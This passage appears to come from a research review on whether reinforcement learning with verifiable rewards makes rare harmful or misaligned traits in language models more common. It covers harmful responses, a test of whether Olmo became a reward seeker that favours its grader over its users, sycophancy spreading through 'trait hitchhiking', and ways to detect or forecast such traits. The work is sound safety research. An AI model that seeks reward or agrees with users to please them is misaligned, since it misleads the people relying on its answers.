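Narrowing could make harmful responses rarer or more common. If it concentrates probability on refusals, as the loss of variety in preference training might suggest, they would become rarer. But a checker that grades mathematics gives no reward for refusing a harmful request. RLVR affects responses to such requests only because the model uses the same weights for them as for the training problems, and that effect could increase or reduce harmful responses.

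Settling this would require estimates of how often rare harmful behaviour, at rates of one in thousands or less, occurs in the same model before and after RLVR. None of the studies described here provides them. Angell and colleagues tested only finished models. Jones and colleagues included two base models to check the accuracy of their forecasts, but did not use them to isolate the effect of any training stage.

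*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but for a different purpose. It tested whether RLVR made Olmo 3 prioritise pleasing whatever grades it over pleasing its users or obeying the law. The test used invented documents to teach each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else, then checked which the model favoured. RLVR had no such effect, although Apollo Research and OpenAI had found one in another model. This is mildly reassuring about Olmo's general preferences, but it is little evidence about behaviour that appears once in 100,000 responses, which could become ten times more common without visibly changing an average.

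### Could developers see a rare trait growing?

A developer without before-and-after measurements of the tail might try to predict which traits RL will amplify. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Apollo Research hopes that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the cause.

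A separate method shows how such accounting can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let *s* be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if not, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The trait's frequency *T* then changes by

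$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) = T\,(\bar{\omega}_s - 1)$$

where ω̄_s is the average of ω over responses with the trait. The reward does not have to mention the trait. Suppose 10% of responses agree with a user's suggestion, and these are right 70% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. An update that makes every right answer 10% more likely, and wrong ones correspondingly less likely, raises the share of agreeing responses from 10% to almost 10.4%.

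Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

That agreement shows that sampling can estimate the terms accurately, but it is not a forecast, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the updated model. A developer can use the equation to detect that a trait is growing, but would have to extrapolate to predict whether it will keep growing.

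Rare traits are harder to detect. If a trait starts at one in a million and each update multiplies it by 1.0375, as in the example above, it reaches 1% after about 250 updates. But Soubki and colleagues used 2,048 responses to estimate the change at each update, and a sample that size has only a 0.2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million trait. If no response has the trait, the estimated covariance is exactly zero, whatever the true covariance is. An early warning based on ordinary samples would therefore usually miss the trait until it was already fairly common.

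*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts an actual forecast, using the model from before RL. It reports that the frequency of alignment-relevant behaviours at that stage helps to predict their later frequency, but that RL can change it dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the behaviour's average advantage under the reward:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

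The change per batch is thus proportional to the behaviour's frequency π times its average advantage *Ā*, with κη a constant for the training recipe. This is the same feedback loop that favours common solutions over rare ones. After fitting the constant on one run, the developers used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. This is good evidence that RL's effect on rewards is partly predictable, but the test didn't measure the frequency of one-in-a-million behaviours.

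*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold for rare actions in a small simulated world. RL amplified a new action only if enough groups of rollouts were likely to contain a success that used it, and researchers could estimate the number of such groups before training. With eight rollouts per group, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million rollouts would appear in about eight of every million groups. Small experiments would almost never reinforce it, but a very large RL run might.

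More varied training tasks could help a rare trait pass such a threshold. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. With more diverse training, reward-seeking could take over from a lower starting probability, because it earns reward on every task, while a specialised habit earns it on only a few. Huang and colleagues' theory of strategy collapse makes a similar prediction for problem-solving methods. If both are right, narrow experiments on mathematics could underestimate how easily broad RL amplifies a rare but widely useful trait.

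A developer who knows which trait to look for can track it before it appears in samples. They can collect or write examples of the trait and calculate their probability under each successive checkpoint, as Nguyen and colleagues did with correct solutions. A steady rise would be a warning even while the trait was too rare to sample, although it could also mean that the model was adopting the examples' wording without the behaviour. Importance sampling could reduce that problem by estimating the total probability of the behaviour in all its forms at each checkpoint. Both methods can detect only traits that someone has thought to look for.
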